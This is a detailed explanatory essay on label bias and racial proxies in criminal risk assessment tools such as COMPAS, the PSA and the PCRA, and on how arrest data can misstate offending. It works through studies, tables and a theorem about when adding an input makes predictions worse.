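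Suppose 40% of the people in each of two groups commit one new crime within two years. Police arrest 50% of the offenders in group A and 30% of the offenders in group B, and they never arrest anyone by mistake.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 40% | 40% |
| Offences that lead to arrest | 50% | 30% |
| People with a new arrest | 20% | 12% |
| People with a new arrest if the arrest rates are reversed | 12% | 20% |

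A tool calibrated to rearrest gives group A an average score of 20% and group B an average score of 12%, although the two groups reoffend equally often. The same 15% score also means a 30% chance of reoffending in group A (0.15 divided by 0.5) but a 50% chance in group B (0.15 divided by 0.3).

If the arrest rates were reversed, the tool would wrongly make group A look safer than group B, so label bias can work for or against either group. If group A is Black, the first case resembles drug enforcement in Seattle, and the reversed case resembles a neighbourhood where police solve few assaults. If police arrested 40% of offenders in both groups, every score would be too low, but the comparison between the groups would be right.

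The size of the bias also depends on how often people offend. If each offence carries an independent chance *q* of arrest, the chance of at least one arrest after *k* offences is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. If *q* is 50% for one group and 30% for another, their chances of at least one arrest are 50% and 30% after one offence, but 97% and 83% after five. Label bias therefore matters most for people who offend once or twice, and these are also the people judges are most likely to be unsure about.

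*Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* (Neil and Zanger-Tishler, 2024) reviewed the evidence and concluded that most research on algorithmic bias effectively treats arrest as an unbiased measure of offending, and that few studies have tried to measure how much bias results. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025), a study of racial disparities among people with COMPAS scores, still defines recidivism as the time from release to rearrest.

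### How much hidden crime would change the verdict on a tool

Nobody can count the offences that police never learn about. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) used a sensitivity analysis to examine how many there would have to be to overturn a conclusion about a tool.

They start with two assumptions, which they admit are implausible. Police never arrest an innocent person, and they catch every Black defendant who reoffends. The second assumption is a simplification that lets them study the difference between the groups, and they drop it in a supplement. The missing offenders are then all white defendants who reoffended but escaped arrest, and a single number sets how many there are:

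*α* = (share of white defendants who reoffend) − (share of white defendants with a new arrest)

An *α* of 0.05 means 5% of all white defendants are hidden reoffenders. The method makes no assumption about which 5%, so it calculates the most and least favourable possibilities and reports the range between them.

The rearrest rates of Black and white defendants in ProPublica's data were 12 percentage points apart, so the two groups would have reoffended at the same rate if *α* were 0.12, or about 296 white defendants. Putting ProPublica's counts into the formulas shows that COMPAS's error rates would still be unequal in that case, even though many people regard that inequality as a by-product of unequal base rates.

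| | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 45% | 28% |
| White defendants, no hidden reoffenders | 23% | 48% |
| White, all 296 labelled low risk | 29% | 60% |
| White, 296 labelled like other white reoffenders | 16% | 48% |
| White, all 296 labelled higher risk | 4% | 37% |

White defendants have the lower false positive rate and the higher false negative rate in every row. The white false positive rate falls if more than 23% of the hidden reoffenders had a higher-risk label, and the white false negative rate rises if more than 48% had a low-risk label. Everyone has one label or the other, so at least one of the two racial gaps must widen. The paper used ProPublica's uncorrected file, but Barenstein's correction moves the thresholds by only about a percentage point.

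This result depends on the hidden reoffenders being white. If the extra hidden reoffenders were Black, both gaps would narrow as long as between 45% and 72% of them had a higher-risk label. That is quite likely, given how COMPAS labelled the Black defendants whom police did arrest again.

Northpointe's defence is more fragile. The usual test of calibration is a logistic regression that predicts rearrest from the score and the defendant's race. A tool passes if race adds nothing statistically significant to the prediction, and COMPAS passed. Fogliato and colleagues found that COMPAS could fail this test at *α* = 0.04, or about 98 hidden reoffenders among the white defendants, if they had particular scores. At *α* = 0.07, or about 172, it would fail whatever their scores were. In a second test, which compares the groups at each of the ten score levels, 20 hidden reoffenders were enough to make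 COMPAS fail if they all had a score of 8.

The figure of 20 is the least persuasive of these, because nobody has a reason to expect hidden reoffenders to cluster at one score, and a tool can fail a significance test over a difference too small to matter to a judge. The threshold of 0.07 is stronger evidence because it does not assume the worst case. COMPAS's ability to rank white defendants is even less certain. Its AUC for them was about 0.69 for rearrest, but for reoffending it could be from 0.63 to 0.76 if *α* is 0.05, and from 0.51 to 0.84 if *α* is 0.12.

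In Pennsylvania, the same method casts doubt on a finding that a tool was unfair to white people. The state's sentencing commission had reported that its tool seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. The researchers did not have that tool, so they built a substitute from the commission's records of people sentenced between 2004 and 2006, and it also seemed to overestimate white offenders' risk. They calculated that the substitute could be calibrated for reoffending if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders had reoffended without being rearrested. For that to be true, police would have had to miss only 6.9% of white reoffenders and no Black reoffenders.

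If the commission lowered white offenders' scores to match their arrests, it would widen the racial gap in scores, even though the error might be in the arrest data. The figure of 1,001 missed people is a threshold, and the calculation cannot establish that police did miss that many. Other evidence has to show whether the real figure is higher or lower, and for which group.

### Violent arrests as a safer measure

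Many researchers try to avoid label bias by testing tools only on arrests for violent crime, because the racial mix of attackers described by victims roughly matches that of the people police arrest, and officers have less freedom to ignore a stabbing than marijuana possession. In 2021, Fogliato and colleagues tested this idea on police records from 16 states for 2007 to 2016. The records come from the National Incident-Based Reporting System, through which police departments send the FBI details of each crime they know about, including the offender's apparent race and whether they made an arrest. The researchers kept incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white.

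| Offence | Incidents | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

White offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested for each type of offence studied, and much more likely for robbery and assault. Black people made up 76% of the robbers in these records, but the arrest rates imply that they made up only about 63% of those arrested. If the records are right, a tool trained on violent arrests would tend to understate Black offenders' risk of committing robbery or assault relative to white offenders', as in the reversed case of the two-group example.

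Much of the gap comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In Nashville and its surroundings, 54% led to an arrest and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders. Detroit had the same effect in Michigan, with an arrest rate of 20% compared with 43% in the rest of the state.

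Across the states, the gap for simple assault averaged 6 percentage points, about half the overall gap. Some of it remained within individual police departments. Police may put less effort into solving crimes with Black victims, or victims and witnesses who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Departments may also differ in which incidents they record.

If two men each commit one assault after release, one in Nashville and one in Memphis, the man in Memphis is much less likely to be rearrested and so counted as a failure in the data. A statewide tool trained on that data would rate people like him as safer, even if every officer in both cities ignored race.

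The researchers also tried to isolate the effect of race with a logistic regression that adjusted for the ages and sexes of those involved, injuries, weapons, whether the victim knew the offender, and features of the police department. The odds of arrest were 27% higher for white robbers than for Black robbers, but only 3% to 4% higher for white people who committed assault. The differences for rape and murder were not statistically significant.

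They then checked whether these estimates were stable by refitting the model to samples with different mixes of cases. The race coefficient changed size and sometimes sign, though it should have stayed about the same if the model were right. White offenders were usually more likely than Black offenders to be arrested when the victim was white, but the difference shrank or reversed when the victim was Black. The difference was large for middle-aged offenders and small for the young and the old. A single number for the effect of an offender's race on arrest would therefore depend on which crimes were in the sample.

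A study by Lantz and Wenger, described in the 2021 paper, gives a reason to doubt the adjusted figures. Using data from the same reporting system, they also found lower arrest rates for Black offenders overall. But among crimes that Black and white people had committed together, the Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested. That comparison holds the victim, place and police department constant, which no regression on these records fully does, though people who commit crimes in mixed-race groups may be unusual.

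The police records also omit crimes that nobody reported, list most Hispanic people as white, and probably include some arrests of the wrong person. Despite these weaknesses, the differences between Memphis and Nashville are too large to dismiss, and they undermine the idea that violent arrests are a neutral measure of violence.

### Simulating the crimes that records miss

Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to estimate how much hidden crime affects real tools. They used court records from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, because the records identify individuals, which let them assemble each person's history. They sampled 10,000 people with records between 1992 and 2012 and calculated four scores for each: the Public Safety Assessment's scales for new arrests and new violent arrests, the Virginia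 Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI), and the British Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS3).

The analysis has five steps.

1. Match Black and white people of the same sex and age band who have similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence, and compare their scores.

2. Estimate how often each offence leads to arrest for each combination of race, sex and age. For drug offences and drunk driving, the researchers used a national survey that asks people about their own behaviour and arrests. For violent and property crime, they used the national survey of victims.

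3. Divide arrests by the arrest rate to estimate the total number of crimes. If a group has 100 arrests for an offence and 2% of those offences lead to arrest, its members committed 5,000 of them, and 4,900 are missing from the records. If the arrest rate is 4%, they committed 2,500.

4. Assign the missing crimes to individuals by a weighted lottery. Each person's weight is the average number of missing crimes per person in the group plus *ω* times that person's own arrests for the offence. If the average is five and *ω* is 1, someone with three arrests has a weight of 8 and someone with none has a weight of 5.

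5. Match people again, this time on their arrests and simulated crimes together, and compare the same scores as before.

Who counts as similar changes between the first and last steps, but the tools' scores do not, because they depend only on the real records. The table shows how much higher Black people's scores were, in percentage points of each tool's range.

| Tool | Matched on arrests | Matched on arrests and simulated crimes |
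|---|---|---|
| PSA, new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| PSA, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| OGRS3 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| VPRAI | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The paper's summary gives these ranges as 0.5 to 2.8 points and 4.5 to 11.0 points. On the PSA's scale from 1 to 6, a gap of 7.1 points is about a third of one score level. That is small for any one person, but it is an average, so it could mean that about one Black person in three scores a level higher than a white person with the same simulated history.

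The simulated arrest rates differ most for drugs, but there is also a gap on the violent-arrest scale because it gives a point for any prior conviction and a point for any pending charge. A drug case therefore raises someone's score for violence, so changing the outcome to violent arrests does not remove drug enforcement from the inputs.

### Testing the simulation's assumptions

The direction of the result follows almost automatically from the method. The tools score arrests, and the surveys imply that Black people are arrested more often for the same number of offences, especially drug offences. Black people will therefore tend to score higher than others who have committed the same number of crimes. The study is useful for its estimate of the size of the gap, but that estimate depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

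The study's main results are based on the assumption that people with records committed all of the missing crimes. The researchers' own estimates are much lower. For drug use, they put the share at 41% for Black men aged 18 to 34 and 37% for white men of that age. Using estimated shares made the gaps slightly smaller. But for violent and property crimes, which the drug survey does not cover, they estimated the share from how many people had two or more arrests. This uses rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending, a practice the study itself criticizes.

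No public data can establish the right value of *ω*, which sets how closely hidden crimes follow recorded ones. Zilka and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 and found that the Black–white gap depended more on the choice of tool than on *ω*. That is reassuring, but they used the same *ω* for every group and offence. A single value cannot describe both drug use and robbery if hidden drug use is spread widely while hidden robbery is concentrated in a few people.

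The arrest rates are probably the weakest part. They are national averages applied to one county, and the racial gap in drug arrests varies widely by place. The researchers tested what would happen if the arrest rates for Black people were two, three or five times as high as estimated, and the gap on the PSA's new-arrest scale rose to 8.5, 11.1 and 14.2 points. They did not test lower rates because, they reasoned, a smaller disparity would not increase the harm. This is a reasonable way to explore how bad the problem might be, but it doesn't show how far the main estimate could fall if Houston's police were more even-handed than the national average.

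The results for Hispanic people are not informative. The gap between Hispanic and white people on the new-arrest scale rose only from 0.8 to 0.9 points, but the victim survey had too few Hispanic offenders to give separate arrest rates. The researchers had to apply white arrest rates to Hispanic people for every offence except drugs and drunk driving, which would hide most differences in arrest rates between the two groups.

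The study compares people with the same estimated past conduct, and the 7.1 points are an estimate of how much higher the PSA scores those who are Black. This is slightly different from label bias in the predicted outcome. A judge wants to know about the future, and two people who have committed the same crimes may not be equally likely to reoffend, so the 7.1 points don't measure how much the PSA exaggerates a Black defendant's risk.

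### Why the 2021 and 2023 studies seem to disagree

The 2021 study found that police were less likely to arrest Black offenders for the same violent crime, while the 2023 study found that tools score Black people too highly for the same conduct. Fogliato worked on both studies. Their findings are compatible because they cover different crimes, and which effect is larger depends on the mix of crimes.

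Suppose police make an arrest in 4% of drug offences by Black offenders and 2% of those by white offenders. For aggravated assault, the rates are 44% for Black offenders and 62% for white offenders, as in the 2021 study.

| Out of every 100 offences | Arrests, Black offenders | Arrests, white offenders |
|---|---|---|
| 95 drug offences and 5 assaults | 6 | 5 |
| 80 drug offences and 20 assaults | 12 | 14 |

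Police behave the same way in both rows, but arrests exaggerate Black offending in the first and white offending in the second. Drug use is far more common than assault, so the first row is closer to the typical record. But when a parole board considers people with histories of violence, their records may be closer to the second.

The studies also count crimes differently, since the 2021 figures are based on crimes known to police, while the 2023 simulation uses surveys that include unreported ones. Black victims tend to report violence to the police more often than white victims, and most violence is between people of the same race. If victims reported 60% of assaults by Black offenders and 45% of those by white offenders, the arrest rates of 44% and 62% for reported assaults would fall to 26% and 28% of all assaults, nearly closing the gap.

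### Convictions and self-reports

Some jurisdictions count only new convictions as reoffending. The Pennsylvania Code defines recidivism as a felony or misdemeanor rearrest within three years that results in a conviction, and it excludes out-of-state charges and technical violations of supervision rules. The Block Center at Carnegie Mellon University analyzed Pennsylvania sentencing data and found that 18.8% of people had a new conviction within three years. The rate was 15% among people with a prior record score of zero.

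A conviction is better evidence than an arrest that a person committed a crime. If police make many baseless arrests in Black neighbourhoods and prosecutors drop them, counting convictions instead removes that source of bias. But it still misses crimes that never led to an arrest. In the two-group example, if 60% of arrests in each group end in conviction, the rates of 20% and 12% become 12% and 7.2%, and group A still looks 1.7 times as risky as group B. Convictions also depend on charging and plea bargaining, which can add racial disparities. Conviction is the better measure where false arrests are the main concern, but using it makes little difference where the problem is uneven detection.

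Self-reports measure offending without relying on police records. In *Racial Bias in Criminal Records*, Grunwald (2024) used the Pathways to Desistance study, which followed young people with serious offences in Philadelphia and in the Arizona county that includes Phoenix. He compared how many crimes people with the same number of arrests said they had committed.

| Offence | Crimes reported by Black subjects, compared with white subjects with the same number of arrests | Implied arrests per crime, Black ÷ white |
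|---|---|---|
| Property | 53% fewer | 2.1 |
| Violent | 30% fewer | 1.4 |
| Drugs | 23% fewer | 1.3 |
| Drunk or drugged driving | 56% fewer | 2.3 |

Grunwald devised a test of the objection that Black subjects may have been less willing to admit to crimes, and found little evidence of this, except possibly for drug trafficking.

His result for violence conflicts with the 2021 study, in which Black offenders had the lower arrest rates. Part of the reason may be that teenagers report many fights that police never record. The samples also differ greatly. Everyone in Pathways was already in serious trouble as an adolescent, and its two urban areas may not resemble the 16 mostly smaller states in the 2021 study. Oddly, the smallest gap is for drugs, where other evidence of over-policing is strongest. On violence, the evidence does not yet support a confident claim in either direction.

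*Perpetuating Disadvantage* found a weaker result in a broader sample, the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which covers young people in general. Among people who reported similar levels of delinquency, the evidence of racial inequality in arrest, conviction and incarceration was mixed, and individual risk factors and socioeconomic status accounted for much of the inequality it found.

Self-reports are useful for checking a tool but could hardly replace arrests in building one. When people answer honestly, they do so because the researchers promise confidentiality. A defendant has no reason to admit unsolved burglaries to a pretrial officer.

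### Correcting the scores

If developers knew how likely each group was to be arrested for an offence, they could correct for it. In the two-group example, dividing 20% by 0.5 and 12% by 0.3 gives a reoffending rate of 40% for both groups. But the same arrest data fit other explanations equally well.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First county: people who reoffend | 40% | 40% |
| First county: offences that lead to arrest | 50% | 30% |
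| Second county: people who reoffend | 50% | 30% |
| Second county: offences that lead to arrest | 40% | 40% |
| Both counties: people with a new arrest | 20% | 12% |

A developer with only arrest records cannot tell the two counties apart, no matter how many records there are. Equalizing the scores would make a tool more accurate in the first county and less accurate in the second.

Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, propose a more flexible version of this correction. In simplified form, their model for crime and arrests is

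*y* = *ax* + *gu* + noise

where *y* is recorded arrests, *x* is how heavily police patrol the person's neighbourhood and *u* is the person's actual offending, which nobody observes. The number *a* measures how much patrols add to arrests when offending stays the same, and *g* measures how strongly offending itself leads to arrest. A second equation describes how offending varies between people and over time.

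Fitting the model requires reliable outside knowledge of some of these quantities. On simulated crime data, where the researchers knew the true values, the method predicted offending better than either a standard regression on arrests or the simpler remedy of leaving out the neighbourhood. When developers lack such knowledge, the researchers recommend trying a range of values and reporting how much the predictions change, which is a sensitivity analysis like the one from 2020.

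Later work has the same limit. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that methods for counteracting label bias rely on simplifying assumptions. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) offers a new way to correct outcomes with systematic errors, but it was developed for general use, not for criminal justice. Police data might supply some of the missing knowledge, but according to the 2021 study, the FBI's incident records are not enough on their own. They cover only crimes known to police and do not identify offenders, so researchers cannot follow one person's crimes over time.

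Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, use label bias to answer critics of algorithmic fairness. The critics say that making a model treat racial groups more equally reduces its accuracy, so courts release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that this loss of accuracy is measured against rearrest. If rearrest exaggerates Black defendants' risk, a fairness constraint can move predictions closer to actual reoffending, and they argue that it can even improve the prediction of violent crime.

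The argument holds for the first county in the table above but not for the second, so whether it applies to Broward County depends on which one Broward resembles. They write that they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. That may be right for drug offences, but it is hard to reconcile with victims' descriptions of robbery offenders, which show a large difference. Their appeal to violent crime does not settle the question either, because ProPublica's data record violence only when it led to an arrest. They have shown that a fairness constraint need not make a tool worse at predicting crime, which is an important correction to the usual argument, but they have not shown that it would make COMPAS better at it.

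Another response is to study crime rates as well as individual outcomes, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) suggests. It warns that relying on rearrest can give a misleading picture of how well a tool predicts new crime. If a county adopts a tool and releases more people, and victims report no more burglaries than before, that is evidence about the policy that does not depend on whom police arrest, though it would not show whether a score of 4 means the same thing for a Black defendant and a white one.

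Zilka and colleagues offer the most practical advice for developers who have to choose now. They suggest giving less weight to arrests for offences where the chance of arrest differs widely between groups, such as drug possession, and checking each tool against local enforcement patterns. Developers can discount drug arrests without estimating anyone's undetected crimes. If drug arrests help to predict the violence that courts most want to prevent, discounting them would make those predictions less accurate, but developers can measure part of that loss by comparing predictions made with and without drug arrests.

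A full correction raises a legal problem as well as a statistical one. Dividing one defendant's score by 0.5 and another's by 0.3 requires using each defendant's race. Mikhaeil and colleagues point out that this may violate the legal rule against treating people differently because of race, even when the purpose is to undo a bias in the arrests.

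## Race-blind inputs and proxies for race

From the 1930s to the 1970s, some American parole authorities openly used race to predict who was dangerous, according to Marquette University Law School's *Racial Disparities and Risk Assessment* (2010), which summarizes work by the law professor Bernard Harcourt. Harcourt's *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (2003) traces statistical parole prediction to Ernest Burgess, a Chicago sociologist who studied 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons in the 1920s.

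Burgess compared parole violation rates by 22 facts about each man, including his father's race or nationality and a "social type" such as hobo, gangster or ne'er-do-well. Recent immigrant groups such as Italians, Poles and Lithuanians violated parole least often, and older immigrant groups such as the Irish, British and Germans most often. The study included 569 Black men, but Burgess reported no violation rate for them. He then gave each man a point for every fact that placed him in a group with a below-average violation rate. Only 1.5% of men with 16 or more points violated parole, compared with 76% of those with two to four. Illinois began using the method in about 1932.

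Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, argue that these early tools grew out of a belief that an inferior class of people was born criminal. Parole boards were supposed to release the "normals" and confine the rest indefinitely, and a score helped tell them apart. Burgess and his students emphasized social causes of crime, but Stevenson and Cox find eugenic concepts and language in his tool as well. They do not think this history alone is reason to condemn today's tools.

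As statistical prediction slowly spread, the lists of inputs got shorter. The federal parole score of the 1970s used seven facts, most of them about past offences, and left out race. Harcourt attributes the shorter lists to a search for simple and efficient prediction, which favoured criminal record over family and neighbourhood. That explains the shorter lists but not the removal of race, since California's first score had only four inputs and race was one of them. The law was probably part of the reason, because by the 1970s American courts demanded a very strong justification from any government that classified people by race.

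### Harcourt's argument about prior record

Harcourt thinks that risk formulas still use race indirectly, although it is no longer one of their inputs. He argued this in *Risk as a Proxy for Race* (2010) and again in a 2015 article with the same title, both written for reformers who hoped that risk scores would help reduce the prison population.

1. Risk scores now depend mainly on prior criminal record.
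2. Prior record has become a proxy for race.
3. White prisoners will therefore get more than their share of the low scores.
4. If officials use the scores to decide whom to release, the Black share of the remaining prisoners will rise.

He also warns of a "ratchet effect", in which high scores damage people's work, education and family life. One of his precedents is the shift towards admitting people to mental hospitals because they were considered dangerous. The non-white share of admissions rose from 18.3% in 1968 to 31.7% in 1978. He would rather send fewer people to prison in the first place.

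Some tools rely more on a person's record than others. On the Public Safety Assessment's new-arrest scale, 11 of the 13 possible points come from the person's record. But the Level of Services Inventory-Revised went back to using many kinds of information. *History, Race, and Prediction*, a review of Harcourt's book on the subject, calls it the most popular tool.

The last step concerns the racial mix of prisoners, not their number. Suppose a prison holds 100 Black and 100 white people, and officials release the 25 Black and 40 white prisoners with low scores. The Black share of those left rises from 50% to 56%, although 25 fewer Black people are in prison. A reformer could reasonably accept that result. Harcourt's objection is strongest if cutting admissions would reduce the prison population by as much without raising the Black share.

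### The federal probation study

In *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016) tested parts of this argument on the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA). Federal probation officers use the PCRA to decide how closely to supervise people and what help to offer them. It has 15 items worth up to 18 points, and half of those points come from the criminal history section. Lowenkamp advises against using the PCRA for sentencing or release without further research.

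The researchers started with 48,475 Black and white people whom officers had assessed between 2010 and 2013. They matched each Black person with a white person of the same age, sex and type of offence, which left 33,074 people, though the paper's abstract gives 34,794. They followed everyone for at least a year.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, matched sample | 7.37 | 6.23 |
| Average score, before matching | 7.65 | 5.79 |
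| Any new arrest, matched sample | 31% | 24% |
| New violent arrest, matched sample | 9% | 6% |

Criminal history accounted for 66% of the 1.1-point gap in the matched sample, and employment and education for another 28%. Before matching, the gap was 1.9 points, and criminal history accounted for 73% of it. Age may explain some of the difference between the two samples, because the criminal history section gives up to two points for being young and the Black people in the full sample were younger.

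These results support Harcourt's view that prior record drives much of the racial gap in scores. Skeem and Lowenkamp nevertheless reject the word "proxy". They use a definition from the statistician Helena Kraemer and her colleagues, under which criminal history is a proxy for race only if race alone predicts rearrest as well as any combination of the two. Race alone predicted it much less well. The correlation with violent arrest was 0.05 for race and 0.21 for criminal history. Skeem and Lowenkamp instead call criminal history a mediator, a link in a chain between race and arrest, and calculate that 76% of the association between race and violent arrest ran through it.

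That is a weak reply to Harcourt, because if police arrest Black people more readily and a tool counts the arrests, criminal history will be this kind of link. But the study does show that a criminal record contains much more information than race does, so a tool that uses it does not simply sort people by race.

Skeem and Lowenkamp also deny that biased records were merely predicting biased arrests. They note that criminal history predicted violent arrest about equally well for both groups, but a record could do that and still exaggerate one group's offending. Their better evidence is that similar tools also predict self-reported offending. Their main test relies on violent arrests as the least biased outcome available, but arrest rates differ widely between cities such as Memphis and Nashville, which makes that outcome less neutral than they assumed.

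The size of the racial gap in criminal history depends on how a developer measures that history. Researchers often express the gap as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. For the number of prior arrests in the PCRA, *d* was 0.41. Skeem and Lowenkamp cite values of 0.19 to 0.29 for the criminal history scores in four jurisdictions' sentencing guidelines, and only 0.06 for another multi-item scale that predicts reoffending well. A developer can therefore shrink the gap considerably while keeping criminal history as an input.

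### Three definitions of a proxy

Harcourt and his critics disagreed partly about what "proxy" means. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, finds no agreed definition of the term among programmers or judges. American courts have treated ancestry and location as proxies for race, but have declined to do the same for pending criminal charges or hairstyles closely associated with race. Three definitions cover most uses of the term.

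- **Correlation.** An input is a proxy if it helps you guess a person's race.
- **Prediction through race.** An input is a proxy if it helps to predict rearrest only because it is associated with race. Among people of a single race, it would be useless.
- **Descent from discrimination.** An input is a proxy if discrimination, past or present, is the reason it differs between racial groups.

The definitions give different answers for four common or proposed inputs.

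| Input | Correlated with race | Predicts only through race | Descends from discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior arrests | Yes | No | Partly, most clearly for drugs |
| Age at first arrest | Probably | No | Partly |
| Postcode | Strongly, in segregated cities | Probably not | Largely, through housing |
| Employment | Yes | No | Partly, through hiring |

The clearest evidence for the middle column comes from a model trained only on white defendants, which cannot use differences between Black and white people to make predictions. In *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (Berk and Elzarka, 2019), the strongest predictor in such a model was the age at which a person was first charged as an adult, followed by the number of earlier arrests for property crime. Postcode would probably also help predict arrest among white defendants, because heavy policing raises the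 chance of arrest for residents of every race.

Age at first arrest can depend on policing, even though it seems like a plain biographical fact. Suppose two boys each commit one offence a year from the age of 14, and one lives in a more heavily policed area. If each of his offences has a 50% chance of leading to arrest, his first arrest comes at 15 on average. If the chance is 20% for the other boy, his first arrest comes at 18 on average. For the rest of his life, the first boy will appear to have started offending earlier, although both began at the same age.

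Critics of risk assessment disagree about employment. The legal scholar Sonja Starr objects to its use because being out of work does not make anyone more blameworthy, but she accepts prior record, which is Harcourt's main objection. In the PCRA study, employment and education predicted rearrest about equally well for Black and white people, and the racial gap in these factors was *d* = 0.33. Unemployment, unlike an old arrest, can also end. Among high-risk people on federal supervision, 79% were unemployed at their first assessment and 49% at their second.

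Correlation is too broad a test to be much use, since nearly every input correlates with race to some degree, and a person's online purchases may reveal more about their race than their postcode does. Kraemer's definition is too narrow, because almost no input that a developer would want to use would count as a proxy under it. Descent from discrimination is closest to what Harcourt and other critics care about, but it is the hardest to establish and is usually a matter of degree, so it can guide a decision about an input but will rarely settle it.

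### Removing the part that works through race

Yang and Dobbie, in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, distinguish the direct effect of using race from the "proxy effect" of using inputs that are correlated with it. A proxy effect can be measured. Suppose that, when a developer includes race, the best formula for the chance of rearrest is

*y* = *a* + *bx* + *cr*

where *x* is the number of prior arrests and *r* is 1 for Black people and 0 for white people. If the developer leaves race out, the weight on each prior arrest changes from *b* to *b* + *cd*, where *d* is now the increase in the chance that a person is Black with each additional prior arrest. The term *cd* is the proxy effect.

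For example, suppose each prior arrest adds 2 percentage points to the chance of rearrest, and Black people's chance is 5 points higher than that of white people with the same record. If the share of people who are Black rises by 4 percentage points with each additional arrest (*d* = 0.04), the race-blind formula adds 2.2 points per arrest. The extra 0.2 points (5 × 0.04) appear only because prior arrests partly stand in for race.

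A developer can remove the extra weight by including race when fitting the formula and then giving everyone the same value of *r* when scoring them. In a tool like the PCRA this would change little, because race added nothing statistically significant once the researchers knew a person's total score, at least for predicting any new arrest. The method also keeps the 2 points for each arrest, so if over-policing gave a man three extra arrests, he still gets six extra points. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* makes the more basic objection that race may not be separable from its proxies, because officials have historically used ancestry, birthplace and similar facts to decide what race a person is.

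### When an extra input makes predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that adding an input to a formula can make it worse when there is label bias. Developers often assume that another input can only help, because the formula can assign zero weight to one that turns out to be useless.

Let *Y* be reoffending, *Y*′ rearrest, *X* the inputs a tool already uses, and *Z* an input that the developer might add. The developer has to train on rearrest, so the choice is between a short formula and a long one:

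*S* = E[*Y*′ | *X*]

*L* = E[*Y*′ | *X*, *Z*]

Here E[*Y*′ | *X*] means the average of *Y*′ among people with the same *X*. The theorem concerns the covariance between the long formula's predictions and reoffending, which is positive if the two rise together and negative if one falls as the other rises. If

Cov(*L*, *Y* | *X*) ≤ 0

then

E[(*S* − *Y*)²] ≤ E[(*L* − *Y*)²]

The short formula predicts reoffending at least as well as the long one if, among people who are alike on the inputs the tool already has, those with higher scores from the long formula are no more likely to reoffend. When the long formula is linear in *Z*, the tool should leave *Z* out if, among people with the same *X*, *Z* is associated with more rearrest but less reoffending, or with less rearrest but more reoffending.

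The proof rests on the fact that, among people with the same *X*, the long formula's predictions average out to the short formula's. Adding *Z* therefore changes the squared error for those people by

Var(*L* | *X*) − 2 Cov(*L*, *Y* | *X*)

The first term is the extra spread that *Z* adds to the scores. This spread makes predictions worse unless it tracks reoffending closely enough. If police arrested everyone who reoffended and nobody else, the covariance would equal the variance, and adding *Z* could never make predictions worse. With label bias, adding *Z* can make them worse even when the covariance is positive, as long as it is less than half the variance. The theorem's condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

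Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two people who have the same arrest record but live in differently policed areas. Suppose each was arrested three times in three years for selling drugs. Police make an arrest for 30% of sales in the first person's area and 10% in the second's, and the average person in this market makes 20 sales in three years. Suppose also that people's behaviour tends to move halfway back to that average.

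| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 3 | 3 |
| Past sales | 10 | 30 |
| Expected future sales | 15 | 25 |
| Expected future arrests | 4.5 | 2.5 |

A formula that uses only past arrests gives both people the same score. Adding the area improves its predictions of arrests, but the formula then ranks the person who will sell less as the greater risk.

The result depends on how strongly place is related to behaviour. In the researchers' simulated version of the example, adding the neighbourhood made predictions of behaviour worse when that relationship was weak. Under their settings, the expression for the squared error shows that this happens below a correlation of about 0.38. The simple rule about opposite signs guarantees worse predictions only below about 0.09.

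They also used real records of 25,918 felony cases from a large American county between 2013 and 2019. The short formula used age and the number of prior arrests, and the long one added whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Both predicted rearrest. Since nobody knew who had really reoffended, the researchers simulated it, giving each person a chance of reoffending whose log-odds were

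−1 − 0.01 × age + 0.5 × prior arrests + *ρZ*

where *Z* is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 elsewhere. For a 30-year-old with two prior arrests, the chance is 43% outside such a district. Inside one, it is 31% if *ρ* is −0.5 and 55% if *ρ* is 0.5. The short formula ranked people better by simulated reoffending when *ρ* was negative, and the long one did better when *ρ* was sufficiently positive.

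This test cannot establish which value of *ρ* is right for the county, but it lets developers see how much depends on their assumptions. The paper's other test used health data that included a measure of the true outcome. Models trained to predict medical costs found more seriously ill patients when the researchers left out demographic details and past costs, reducing the inputs from 150 to 128.

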